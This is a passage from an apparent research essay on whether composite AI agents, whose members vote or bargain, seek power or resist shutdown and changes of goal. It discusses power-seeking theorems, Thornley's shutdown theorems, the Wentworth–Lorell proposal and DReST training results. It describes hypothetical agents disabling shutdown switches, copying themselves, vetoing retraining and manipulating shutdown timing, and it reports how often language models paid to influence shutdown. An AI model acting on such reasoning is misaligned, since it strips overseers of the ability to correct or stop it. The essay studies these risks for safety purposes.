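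They can do so in several ways. If they combine their goals using fixed weights that don't depend on fallbacks, outside holdings don't affect anyone's share. If they own all new holdings jointly and would divide them equally in a break-up, each acquisition raises both fallbacks by the same amount, so the buyer spends 0.4 units without gaining a bargaining advantage. A binding agreement to split the 100 units evenly would also remove any advantage from buying, and would save each member 8 units.

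Changing what happens after a failed negotiation can also work. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008), if the players fail to agree, a player chosen at random with equal probability decides the outcome. In the example, each member would have an even chance of taking all 100 units, whatever it held outside. Holdings that are useful only after a break-up would then be worthless, because no break-up would occur.

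A veto over acquisitions is simpler still. The second member loses half a unit for every unit the first acquires, so it would block the acquisition. The members also wouldn't agree to let each other acquire 20 units, since each would end up with 42 instead of 50. Rivalry can drive the members to expand only if they have some freedom to act separately. That freedom is a problem for agents whose members mistrust one another too much to merge. These members keep separate controls for protection, but the controls would also let them compete for leverage.

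Commitments have limits, though. In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart note that economists and lawyers generally accept that almost all contracts are incomplete, and that few contracts in 2020 provided for a pandemic. They argue that adding clauses can make matters worse, because each clause gives the parties another precedent to dispute when something unforeseen happens. Their explanation assumes that people feel entitled to more than half of any gain and perform worse when they feel cheated. Members of an artificial agent might not react this way, but they would still have to foresee the situations their agreement was meant to cover.

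Ngo's broader reason for optimism is that the universe is very big and leaves a lot of room for bargains that benefit everyone. One reader replied that this doesn't persuade someone who values each additional resource as much as the last. The outside-holdings example supports this reply, because a unit of leverage raises its owner's share by half a unit whether the members are dividing 100 units or a million. Abundance weakens the motive to gain leverage only if the members value additional resources less as they get more.

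### When rivalry turns outward

A member can gain leverage by taking resources from an outsider or from its rival, but its share rises more per unit taken from the rival. A unit taken from the outsider raises the member's fallback by one and its share by half. A unit taken from the rival also lowers the rival's fallback by one, so the member's share rises by a full unit. If taking the outsider's unit uses up 0.4 units, the member gains 0.1 overall, and it would do better to take from its rival unless doing so uses up more than 0.9.

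Outward expansion is therefore most likely when the members are well defended against each other but outsiders are poorly defended against them. Growing capability could produce this situation, because if all the members become stronger together, taking things from one another stays difficult while taking them from outsiders gets easier.

The kind of resource matters too. Suppose a unit adds a to the common stock while the agent stays together and would be worth b to the member that holds it after a break-up. An undivided agent would pay up to a for it. A member that pays the whole cost itself would pay up to

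½(a + b).

Rivalry then increases acquisition only if b is greater than a, that is, if the resource is worth more as a fallback than in use. The units in the original example were an extreme case, with a = 0 and b = 1. Money, energy and computing power may be worth about as much either way. If so, a member that pays its own costs wants no more of them than an undivided agent would.

If the cost comes out of the common stock, the member will instead spend up to a + b, which exceeds a whenever the resource has any value after a break-up. For a resource with a = b = 1, it would spend nearly two common units to acquire one. People often suspect ministries of expanding this way, using public money to gain staff and territory of their own.

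The effect also requires members that are real parts of the agent and can hold resources separately and survive a break-up. They must acquire their holdings before they permanently settle the division, because more leverage can't increase their shares afterward.

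## Whether the power-seeking theorems cover composite agents

Members' goals determine whether they agree to take a resource, veto the attempt or fight over the proceeds. Power-seeking theorems are meant to avoid that dependence by counting goals. The method is to take any goal and work out how an agent would act under each way of rearranging it. If most rearrangements lead the agent to stay alive or keep its options open, someone who knows nothing about its goal has some reason to expect that behaviour.

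*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a particularly general power-seeking theorem. An earlier result by Turner and others covered only agents that choose optimally. The 2022 theorem requires only a decision rule whose choice changes in the right way when its goal changes. Many composite agents have such a rule, but an agent whose members can each veto leaving shutdown does not.

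### The theorem for a single goal

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man, in which a character moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the best one. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
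|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

These six utility functions form an orbit, the set of all permutations of a given goal. The agent chooses death under two of them and survival under four.

To generalize this, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and the two fruits. Let θ be the agent's goal, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that it picks an outcome in A. A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B:

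if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

In the example, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this. In every orbit, a simply retargetable rule favours B for at least as many goals as it favours A.

Swapping death with the apple also works, and having two such swaps gives a stronger result. A rule is retargetable n times if there are n permutations that each turn every goal in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B. The new goals must all be ones the agent could have, and no two permutations may produce the same new goal. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least n times as many goals favouring B as goals favouring A.

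The proof is a counting argument. Suppose k goals in an orbit favour A. The first permutation turns them into k goals that favour B, all different because permutations are reversible. Each of the other permutations produces k more, with no overlap, so at least n × k goals favour B. In the Pac-Man example, k and n are both 2, so four goals favour survival. If there were 99 ways to survive instead of two, an agent that picked its best outcome would choose death under at most one goal in 100.

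The rule doesn't have to be good at achieving the goal. An agent that always picks its worst outcome also survives in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that choose at random but favour better outcomes, and for agents that accept anything above a threshold. More generally, their theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. For the theorem to apply, B must contain n relabelled copies of the options in A, and the relabelling must leave the whole menu of options unchanged.

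The theorem doesn't cover a "stubborn" rule that always picks death, because changing its goal doesn't change its choice. It also doesn't cover agents too incompetent to be redirected. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so rewarding it for items in other rooms made no difference. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword, and swapping the rewards for the sword and a key in the first room would make it leave that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

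### Rules that treat every outcome alike

A weighted sum of the members' utilities is itself a single utility function, so the theorem covers it without changes. Turner and Tadepalli state their result about expected utilities for a single utility function, but their counting theorem allows θ to be anything one can permute, so θ can also be a pair of utility functions, (u₁, u₂), with each permutation applied to both at once.

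Suppose a composite agent gives each outcome the score F(u₁, u₂), where F is a fixed function, and picks the outcome with the highest score. Swapping death and the cherry in both members' utility functions also swaps their scores, so if death had the highest score before, the cherry has it now. Swapping death with the apple instead gives the apple the highest score, so the two swaps never lead to the same pair of utility functions. All three conditions hold, and the agent again chooses survival at least twice as often as death in every orbit.

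The power-seeking theorems cover an agent that maximizes the lowest of its members' utilities. They also cover Nash bargaining if the disagreement point is a fixed utility for each member, because the agent can give the lowest possible score to any outcome that leaves a member below that utility. The fixed utilities might be what each member would get by acting alone, as long as they don't depend on how much the members value shutdown.

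The same is true when outcomes are uncertain. Turner and Tadepalli's proof for expected utilities uses the fact that relabelling the outcomes in both a lottery and a utility function leaves the expected utility unchanged. This holds for each member separately, so the result extends to any rule that depends only on the members' expected utilities. One such rule, the geometric average of those utilities, can violate the independence axiom, so the theorem also covers some agents that don't follow expected utility theory.

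Voting works the same way. If three members vote and the outcome with the most votes wins, swapping two outcomes in every member's preferences swaps the number of votes each one gets. The argument applies to any voting rule that treats all outcomes alike. The theorem can therefore still cover an agent with several members.

### When shutdown is the default

A unanimity rule treats one option differently from the others by making it the default. When shutdown is the default, permuting the members' utilities changes how much they like it but doesn't change its status as the default. Relabelling the options as well doesn't help, because a relabelling that moved shutdown would have to move the default too.

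Suppose death is the default in the Pac-Man example, and the second member ranks the outcomes in the opposite order from the first. The table lists each member's utilities for death, the cherry and the apple, in that order.

| First member | Second member | Highest product of utilities | Unanimity, with death as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 10 | cherry | death |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | apple | death |
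| 5, 10, 0 | 5, 0, 10 | death | death |
| 0, 10, 5 | 10, 0, 5 | apple | death |
| 0, 5, 10 | 10, 5, 0 | cherry | death |
| 5, 0, 10 | 5, 10, 0 | death | death |

The product rule picks the outcome both members rank in the middle, which is death in two of the six cases. The members' rankings stay opposite under every permutation, so one member always prefers death to any given alternative. The unanimity agent therefore never leaves death, and for this pair the unanimity rule behaves exactly like the stubborn rule.

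Nash bargaining has the same result if the disagreement point is the members' payoffs from shutdown, as it would be if an operator switched the agent off whenever its members failed to agree. No other outcome would then leave both members at least as well off as shutdown, so they would have nothing to bargain over. If continued operation were the default instead, the same vetoes would keep the agent running.

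Members that aren't complete opposites fall in between. Across the permutations of the members' utilities, shutdown receives each outcome's pair of utilities equally often. The agent stays shut down whenever shutdown is undominated, meaning that no other outcome is better for both members. The share of an orbit in which it stays shut down therefore equals the share of outcomes that are undominated. If only one outcome in 20 is undominated, the agent stays shut down under one permutation in 20, and if all 20 are undominated, it stays shut down under every permutation.

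Opposite rankings no longer guarantee this if the members can agree to a coin toss. Suppose each member gives its favourite fruit a value of 10, death a value of 2 and the other fruit a value of 0. Their rankings are opposite, but a fair toss between the fruits is worth 5 to each, so both vote to leave. Across the six permutations of these utilities, the agent stays in four, whereas without the coin toss it would stay in all six. In the table, the two members' utilities always sum to 10, so no coin toss could help both.

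### How often random members deadlock

If the members' goals are random, we can calculate the chance that vetoes keep the agent at shutdown. Suppose the agent has two members and can choose any of N outcomes, including shutdown, but can't randomize among them. Each member ranks the outcomes at random, without ties and independently of the other.

Shutdown is equally likely to have any position in the first member's ranking. If it is in position k, the first member would accept only the k − 1 outcomes above it. The second member rejects all of these if shutdown is its own favourite among those k outcomes, which has a probability of 1/k. Averaging over the N positions gives the probability that nothing beats shutdown for both members:

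(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / N.

The table compares this with the probabilities for one member, which stays only if shutdown is its favourite, and for three.

| Outcomes, including shutdown | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 61% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% | 51% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

With three outcomes, adding a second member reverses the tendency, and the agent stays shut down more often than not. But with 100 outcomes, an agent made of two members with vetoes leaves shutdown 95 per cent of the time. Exploration has a similar effect to the one Turner and Tadepalli describe for training methods. An agent that discovers more of its options is more likely to find one that suits both members.

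More members can offset a larger number of options. With ten members, the chance that all of them prefer a given outcome to shutdown is 1 in 1,024, so even with 99 alternatives, the agent stays shut down more than 90 per cent of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the members' goals being independent. Members from the same training might want similar things. If their rankings were identical, a two-member agent with 100 outcomes would stay shut down only 1 per cent of the time. A small chance of complete opposition has a larger effect. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the second ranking exactly reversed the first, and the rankings were otherwise independent, the probability of staying shut down would rise from 5 to about 15 per cent.

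### Power that keeps the old options

The agent in these calculations has to give up shutdown to get something else. Tarsney considers a choice in which an agent can keep all its existing options and gain more. He compares the sets of lotteries open to the agent before and after, and asks which set a "random agent" would choose.

Tarsney's random agent maximizes expected utility. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, leaves every pattern of utilities possible and gives zero probability to complete indifference. If a new set of lotteries extends the old one in every direction, so that the old set lies in its interior, the agent is certain to choose the new set and will even accept a small enough risk to get it. If the new set only adds some lotteries to the old, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.

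The results are weaker when the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in the Pac-Man example. If the copy lies in the interior of the larger set, a random agent is still more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to. If the copy touches the edge, the agent may be equally likely to choose either set.

The result about the interior extends to members with vetoes. Tarsney's proof starts from the best lottery in the smaller set. Because that lottery is in the interior of the larger set, a single agent can improve on it by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Two members can agree on a small shift if it helps them both, and such a shift exists unless their utilities are exactly opposed. If there are more outcomes than members, and the members' utilities are random and independent, a shift that helps every member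 exists with probability 1.

The difference matters for survival. Tarsney suggests, with some idealization, that a surviving agent could always do nothing and so get the same lottery that its shutdown would produce. Suppose that if the agent is shut down, a plot of land is equally likely to become a garden, a library or a car park. The gardens member values these at 1, 0 and 0.4, and the libraries member at 0, 1 and 0.4, so shutdown is worth about 0.47 to each. If the agent survives and can decide what happens to the land, it can toss a coin between the garden and the library. This is worth 0.5 to each member, so both slightly prefer survival.

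Whether vetoes keep an agent shut down therefore depends on how its members value shutdown. If they value it as an outcome in itself, one of them may prefer it to every alternative. If they care only about what happens in the world afterwards, and their preferences are random, there is almost always some plan that they all prefer to shutdown. They still need to find that plan, agree on it and trust each other to carry it out.

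Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. His proof uses the choice between ruling out one outcome and making another more likely. The members of a composite agent can also disagree about this choice.

### Possible goals and the goals that training produces

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggest an agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with human ones. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, which is one of the philosopher David Thorstad's main objections to the theorems.

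Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the example of an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of a decent agent's values would favour one of the three harmful acts, but this doesn't make a decent agent likely to harm her, because it acts on the values it has. The permutations matter only if designers or training could easily have produced those values instead, and Thorstad argues that this must be shown separately.

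Counting permutations can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide between gardens and libraries. It can spend them all in 11 ways, and its default is shutdown, which builds nothing. None of the 11 ways is better for both members than another, so 11 of the 12 outcomes, all except shutdown, are undominated. A unanimity agent would therefore stay shut down under 11 of every 12 permutations. Under the members' actual goals, though, both gain by leaving shutdown and building five of each.

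Designers can also choose the goals of individual members. Suppose they vary only the first member's goal, among the six utility functions in the Pac-Man example, and give the agent a second member that values death at a fixed amount and the fruits at 0. If the agent adds the two utilities and the fixed amount is 6, it chooses death in four cases out of six. If the amount is more than 10, it always does. With death as the default and a unanimity rule, any positive amount guarantees death, because the second member will veto everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always chooses death, since changing the first member's goal can't redirect it. But the designers would have to make sure that the second member had the goal they intended.

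Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count outcomes. They often represent shutdown as a single state. He imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most permutations favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. If it would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

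The calculation for random members has the same weakness. With ten outcomes, two members stay at shutdown 29 per cent of the time. Splitting each of the nine alternatives into 11 slightly different versions gives 100 outcomes and lowers the figure to 5 per cent, even though nothing about the situation has changed. Real members would value the different versions of an outcome similarly, so their rankings would not be random in the way the formula assumes.

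### From useful power to catastrophe

Power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* credits this distinction to Gallow, and Thorstad also relies on it. Thorstad adds that an agent might pursue some power, but not enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments for catastrophe need to show that agents would pursue that much. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, so it falls well short of showing this.

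Gallow also found that random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to keep its options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this favours disempowering humans, because doing so would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges another of Gallow's findings, the bias towards preserving one's desires, by arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that such arguments first need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Such an account is harder to give for a composite agent, because an action can promote one member's goal and set back another's.

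Thorstad argues that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them, because they have several goals. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. How well this argument applies to a composite agent depends on its decision rule. If the agent maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, a large enough amount of money can outweigh any fixed loss of fairness, but it can't override a veto by a member that cares only about fairness. Thorstad's refusal to abandon his scruples even for a great gain is closer to a veto.

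Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers how badly training is likely to go wrong. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would care far too little about whether humanity is disempowered, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. Thorstad accepts that training can produce mistaken goals, as when an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects such errors to become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations.

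As evidence, he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognize the moral problem when someone pointed it out, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do when pursuing a goal on its own. Turner's thesis had already made the similar point that an AI may know what people want it to do and still not do it.

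Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have proved that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. They note that their results are no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. They also acknowledge that a reward function may not describe the goals of the agent it trains. They say they are speculating when they suggest that different rewards would instil different internal goals, and Thorstad objects that this suggestion goes well beyond what they proved.

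Tarsney replies to the sceptics that the idea that agents pursue power by default has some truth in it, but he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. They might have values that make them uninterested in power. He argues that the precise probability matters little in deciding whether to worry, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

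He also considers agents that like or dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, he suggests, an aversion to power is as likely as an attraction to it, so the two roughly cancel out. They no longer cancel out when members have vetoes and the default is not to seek power, because a member with a strong enough aversion can block a bid for power, but a member that is attracted to power can't force one.

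## Whether composite agents resist shutdown and changes of goal

A veto keeps the default in place, so a composite agent's response to shutdown depends on whether its designers made running or stopping the default. If the agent obeys an operator's request to shut down only when every member consents, a single objector can keep it running. If each member independently has an even chance of consenting, two members both consent with probability 1/4, and five all consent with probability 1/32. If the agent instead stops unless every member votes to continue, any one member can shut it down, and five members who each have an even chance of voting to continue all do so with probability 1/32.

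Members can refuse to consent to shutdown without preventing it, because an operator who can cut the power doesn't need their permission. To stay on, the agent would have to act, for example by disabling the switch or copying itself to another computer, and under a unanimity rule every member would have to agree to that too. If each of five members is equally likely to favour shutdown or resistance, independently of the others, they will all agree to shut down one time in 32 and all agree to resist one time in 32. The other 30 times they agree on neither, and the operator can shut the agent down unless doing so requires their consent.

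This distinction fails if the default already includes an action that has the effect of resisting shutdown. An agent might copy its files to a second computer every night to guard against hardware faults. Removing the agent permanently would require stopping the copying, and a single member could veto that, even though the members never agreed to resist shutdown.

### Changes of goal

Suppose two members split a stock of 10 units equally and their owner wants to change the shares from 50/50 to 40/60. The first member's holding would fall from 5 units to 4, so it vetoes the change unless the change also raises the stock above 12.5 units, 40 per cent of which is 5. Adding a third member with an equal share would require a stock above 15 units. The required stock grows without limit as a member's share shrinks towards zero, so no increase can compensate a member for being deleted.

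The stock required differs under other rules. The table shows how large the stock must become before the agent accepts each change, assuming that the fallback gives every member nothing and that each member cares only about how many units it gets.

| Rule | Change to 40/60 | Deletion of the first member |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | above 12.5 | never |
| Nash bargaining, or geometric average over members with equal weights | above 10.2 | never |
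| Sum with equal weights | above 10 | above 10 |

The product of the members' units falls only from 25 to 24 when the shares change, so a small increase in the stock makes up for it. Deletion reduces the product to zero, and no increase can make up for that. The equal-weight sum depends only on the total number of units, so any increase in the stock raises it, however the units are divided.

Members may even accept the deletion of one of them if they don't know which it will be. If a fair coin decides which of two members is deleted, and the survivor gets a stock of 11 units, each expects 5.5 units instead of 5, so both consent. Vetoes over goal change therefore protect members mainly against changes whose direction they can predict.

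Some changes benefit every member. A rewrite might lead the owner to trust the agent with more resources, or replace a decision rule that wastes opportunities. Members could also agree to correct a mistaken belief that hurts all of them.

Ngo points out in *Coalitional agency* that even a goal that protects itself is hard to preserve when the agent's understanding of the world changes. His example is a medieval believer who wants above all for their soul to go to heaven, and later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. If they kept it unchanged, their choices would depend on increasingly convoluted reasoning about what to do if God existed after all. A member in this position might accept a revised version of itself.

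A composite agent would need to trust whoever revised its goals. Ngo suggests that a coalition may need to reorganize its members from time to time, because it can become dysfunctional when many of them weigh in on every decision. But he notes that members will find it hard to trust a reorganization imposed from above. Retraining by a developer is also imposed from above, so members with a veto might refuse even a change that would benefit them all.

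### Thornley's shutdown theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about how hard it is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care about button manipulation in itself. The agent will then try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

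The second theorem suggests that useful agents with complete preferences will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it builds six gardens to a long run in which it builds five, and it could also have a short run in which it builds three. If it has no preference between the short run and the five-garden run, completeness means it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer the six-garden run to the short one. If it prefers more gardens to fewer across long runs with 0 to 10 gardens, it can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of those 11 long runs.

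The third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent builds one garden a day and values each day's garden at 90 per cent of the previous day's. Its future gardens are together worth nine of today's, so it would give up as many as nine to avoid being shut down today. At 99 per cent, it would give up as many as 99.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but will drop it when told to. An artificial agent could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. It might take the request as evidence that continuing would lead to disaster, or it might care about respecting people's wishes.

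If a composite agent needs unanimous agreement to act, one member that respects shutdown requests can block any new act of resistance. However, that member can't make the agent consent to shutdown if continued operation is the default.

### Neutrality about the time of shutdown

The second theorem depends on complete preferences, so Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete ones. Under his proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent can prefer one run to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. It has a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths, which means that it prefers neither, even if one of them is improved.

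Given a straight choice between a short run and a long one, the agent would therefore pick at random. Thornley argues that this doesn't mean it would resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent is never completely certain when shutdown will come. Resisting changes the probabilities of the different shutdown times but doesn't rule any of them out.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a choice in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. An AI has to summarize a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of being shut down early, in which case its summary will score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of being shut down late, in which case its summary will score 9. It can spend some of its time writing a script that changes the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but the lost time would reduce the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent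 that maximized its expected score would write it.

Thornley wants the agent to refuse, because the script lowers the score no matter when shutdown happens. He calls the property he wants agents to have neutrality. If two options allow the same shutdown times, and one is at least as good as the other for every time and better for some, a neutral agent chooses that one. He derives neutrality from POST and some further conditions. He illustrates one of these with a customer who has no preference among the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel, and so wouldn't pay the seller to bias it. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so Thornley concludes that neutral agents will almost never resist.

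He acknowledges exceptions. For example, an agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site was convenient. That would be accidental, and operators could guard against it by having several ways to shut the agent down.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2 dollars. The chance of being shut down straight afterwards is 1 per cent if it works honestly and 99 per cent if it steals. If it isn't shut down, it will earn another 100 dollars. Honest work has an expected return of 100 dollars and theft 3 dollars, but a neutral agent steals, because theft pays 1 dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people could shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

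### Members with different shutdown times

In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth suggested viewing Thornley's agent as a set of members, one for each possible shutdown time. Each member cares only about what happens if shutdown comes at its own time. In the legal example, the early member compares a score of 3 with 1 and the late member compares 9 with 7, so both reject the script. Neither tries to make its own time more likely, because each judges the options as if shutdown were already certain to come at that time.

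Wentworth worried that such members might make a deal to press the button in some situations and prevent a press in others. Whether they would do so depends on when they decide. Suppose the agent will get either a slow job or a quick one, with equal probability, and that early and late shutdown are equally likely. The jobs are worth:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Slow job | 1 | 10 |
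| Quick job | 4 | 5 |

If the agent leaves the button alone, the early member expects 2.5 points and the late member 7.5. Suppose a contract would have the agent give up 1 point to ensure a late shutdown whenever the job is slow, and 1 point to ensure an early shutdown whenever it is quick. An early shutdown would then always come with a quick job, worth 3 points after the deduction, and a late shutdown with a slow job, worth 9. Both members would sign, because each would expect more than if the agent left the button alone.

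Both members would regret the contract once they learned which job they had. With a slow job, for example, manipulating the button lowers the early member's result from 1 to 0 and the late member's from 10 to 9. An agent that decides only after the job arrives will therefore leave the button alone. But even a neutral agent may manipulate the button if it commits to a whole plan in advance, because the plan gives a better expected result for each shutdown time. This is awkward for Thornley, because his argument that agents can keep their incomplete preferences without pursuing dominated strategies relies on agents sticking to plans.

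Thornley discusses a related exception, in which an agent that resists shutdown and survives treats its survival as evidence that it is powerful. He expects this to matter little, partly because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would have no reason to make a serious one. That reasoning doesn't apply to the example with two jobs, where the agent gains from matching the shutdown time to the job.

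Wentworth and Lorell's design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* avoids this problem. Their agent has two members and follows a unanimity rule. Each member reasons as if something outside the agent had fixed the position of the shutdown button, unpressed for one member and pressed for the other. Members that reasoned this way about early and late shutdown wouldn't sign the contract for the two jobs. Each would consider both jobs equally likely at its own shutdown time, so it would expect to lose 1 point by signing and gain nothing.

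The design has other weaknesses. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* pointed out that each member would have a reason to eliminate the other, and so remove its veto, before anyone pressed the button. The balance might also fail if one member became much more intelligent than the other. Another reader objected that an agent whose members act on false beliefs about the button might accept bad bets.

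Vetoes could also prevent useful investment if the agent had a member for every possible shutdown time. A project that loses 1 unit now and gains 10 in every later period is a pure loss to the member with the earliest shutdown time, so that member would veto it. Thornley's later version of neutrality avoids this by letting the agent weigh losses at some shutdown times against gains at others. In effect, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights that it can't change by delaying shutdown.

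Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* that they haven't settled how to divide bargaining power between members that all have vetoes. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) considered a bargain between a member that pursues the original goal and one that wants shutdown, and concluded that it wouldn't solve the shutdown problem.

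A simple case illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the first member gets 10 if the agent keeps running and the second gets 1 if it shuts down, with nothing as the fallback. If q is the probability of shutdown, Nash bargaining maximizes

10(1 − q) × q,

which is largest when q is one half. The agent would try to raise a 10 per cent chance of shutdown and lower a 90 per cent chance, whatever its operators wanted. Wentworth replied to A.H. that the missing element was the members' assumption that the button was fixed, which removes the incentive to manipulate it.

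### Training agents to be neutral

Several of these researchers have tested whether training can produce neutral agents. Their method, DReST, has an agent repeat the same task many times and lowers its reward for choosing a run length it has chosen often. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then performing as well as possible for that length. Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025).

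Cullen and colleagues used larger learning systems in similar worlds, where agents could press a button to delay shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length of run before shutdown, to 1, for choosing evenly between two lengths. In worlds they hadn't seen, DReST agents scored about 0.75, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the others. Cullen and colleagues suggest the random choices may have kept the agents from fitting their training worlds too closely.

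Cullen and colleagues also trained language models to choose between written options. In April 2026, they reported near-maximum neutrality for one model, but they later found that their results were partly due to the order of the options. When they repeated the experiments with four larger models and randomized the order, neutrality scores were 0.65 to 0.88 after DReST, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary training.

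The harder test used choices that the models had not seen in training, like the one about the legal summary. The table shows how often the models gave something up to influence when shutdown came. In the small-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
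| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, and it didn't simply make their answers more random. The models still shifted the shutdown probabilities at least 95 per cent of the time when doing so improved some score and lowered none. But in the main test, all four gave something up to influence shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more, which is far from an agent that never does so. The models were also choosing between described options, not resisting an actual shutdown.

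Further training could also undo the effect. In many standard training environments, an agent can get the highest reward without choosing at random, so ordinary rewards give it no reason to stay neutral. Ordinary training reduced Qwen's neutrality score from 0.23 to 0.03 and raised the rate at which it paid to influence shutdown from 81 to 87 per cent. Giving a DReST model further ordinary training would be a more direct test. The agent might not resist such training, since it may not object to having its preferences completed.

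Thorstad mainly objects that the method makes an agent collect less than it could. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them collects 50.5 coins on average, and the loss grows with the value of the long run. He compares the agent's reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you'll be richer if you haven't paid. That argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores its influence on how long it will run.

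Cullen and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares agents only with the best result possible for the run length they chose. The loss may be smaller in practice, since Thornley's agents choose at random only when an option would rule out some shutdown time. A neutral agent can still invest for the long term, but it won't use resources just to keep itself running, even when its owner would want it to.

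### Resistance under different decision rules

The table applies several decision rules to the choice about the legal summary. In the first row, two members share the score equally. In the second, one member wants a high score and the other wants an early shutdown. In the third, each member cares only about its own shutdown time. For Nash bargaining, the fallback is zero.

| Members | Unanimity, no script by default | Unanimity, script by default | Sum with equal weights | Nash bargaining |
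|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want a high score | writes it | writes it | writes it | writes it |
| One wants a high score, one wants early shutdown | doesn't | writes it | writes it if early shutdown is worth less than 1 point | doesn't |
| Each has its own shutdown time | doesn't | doesn't | doesn't | doesn't |

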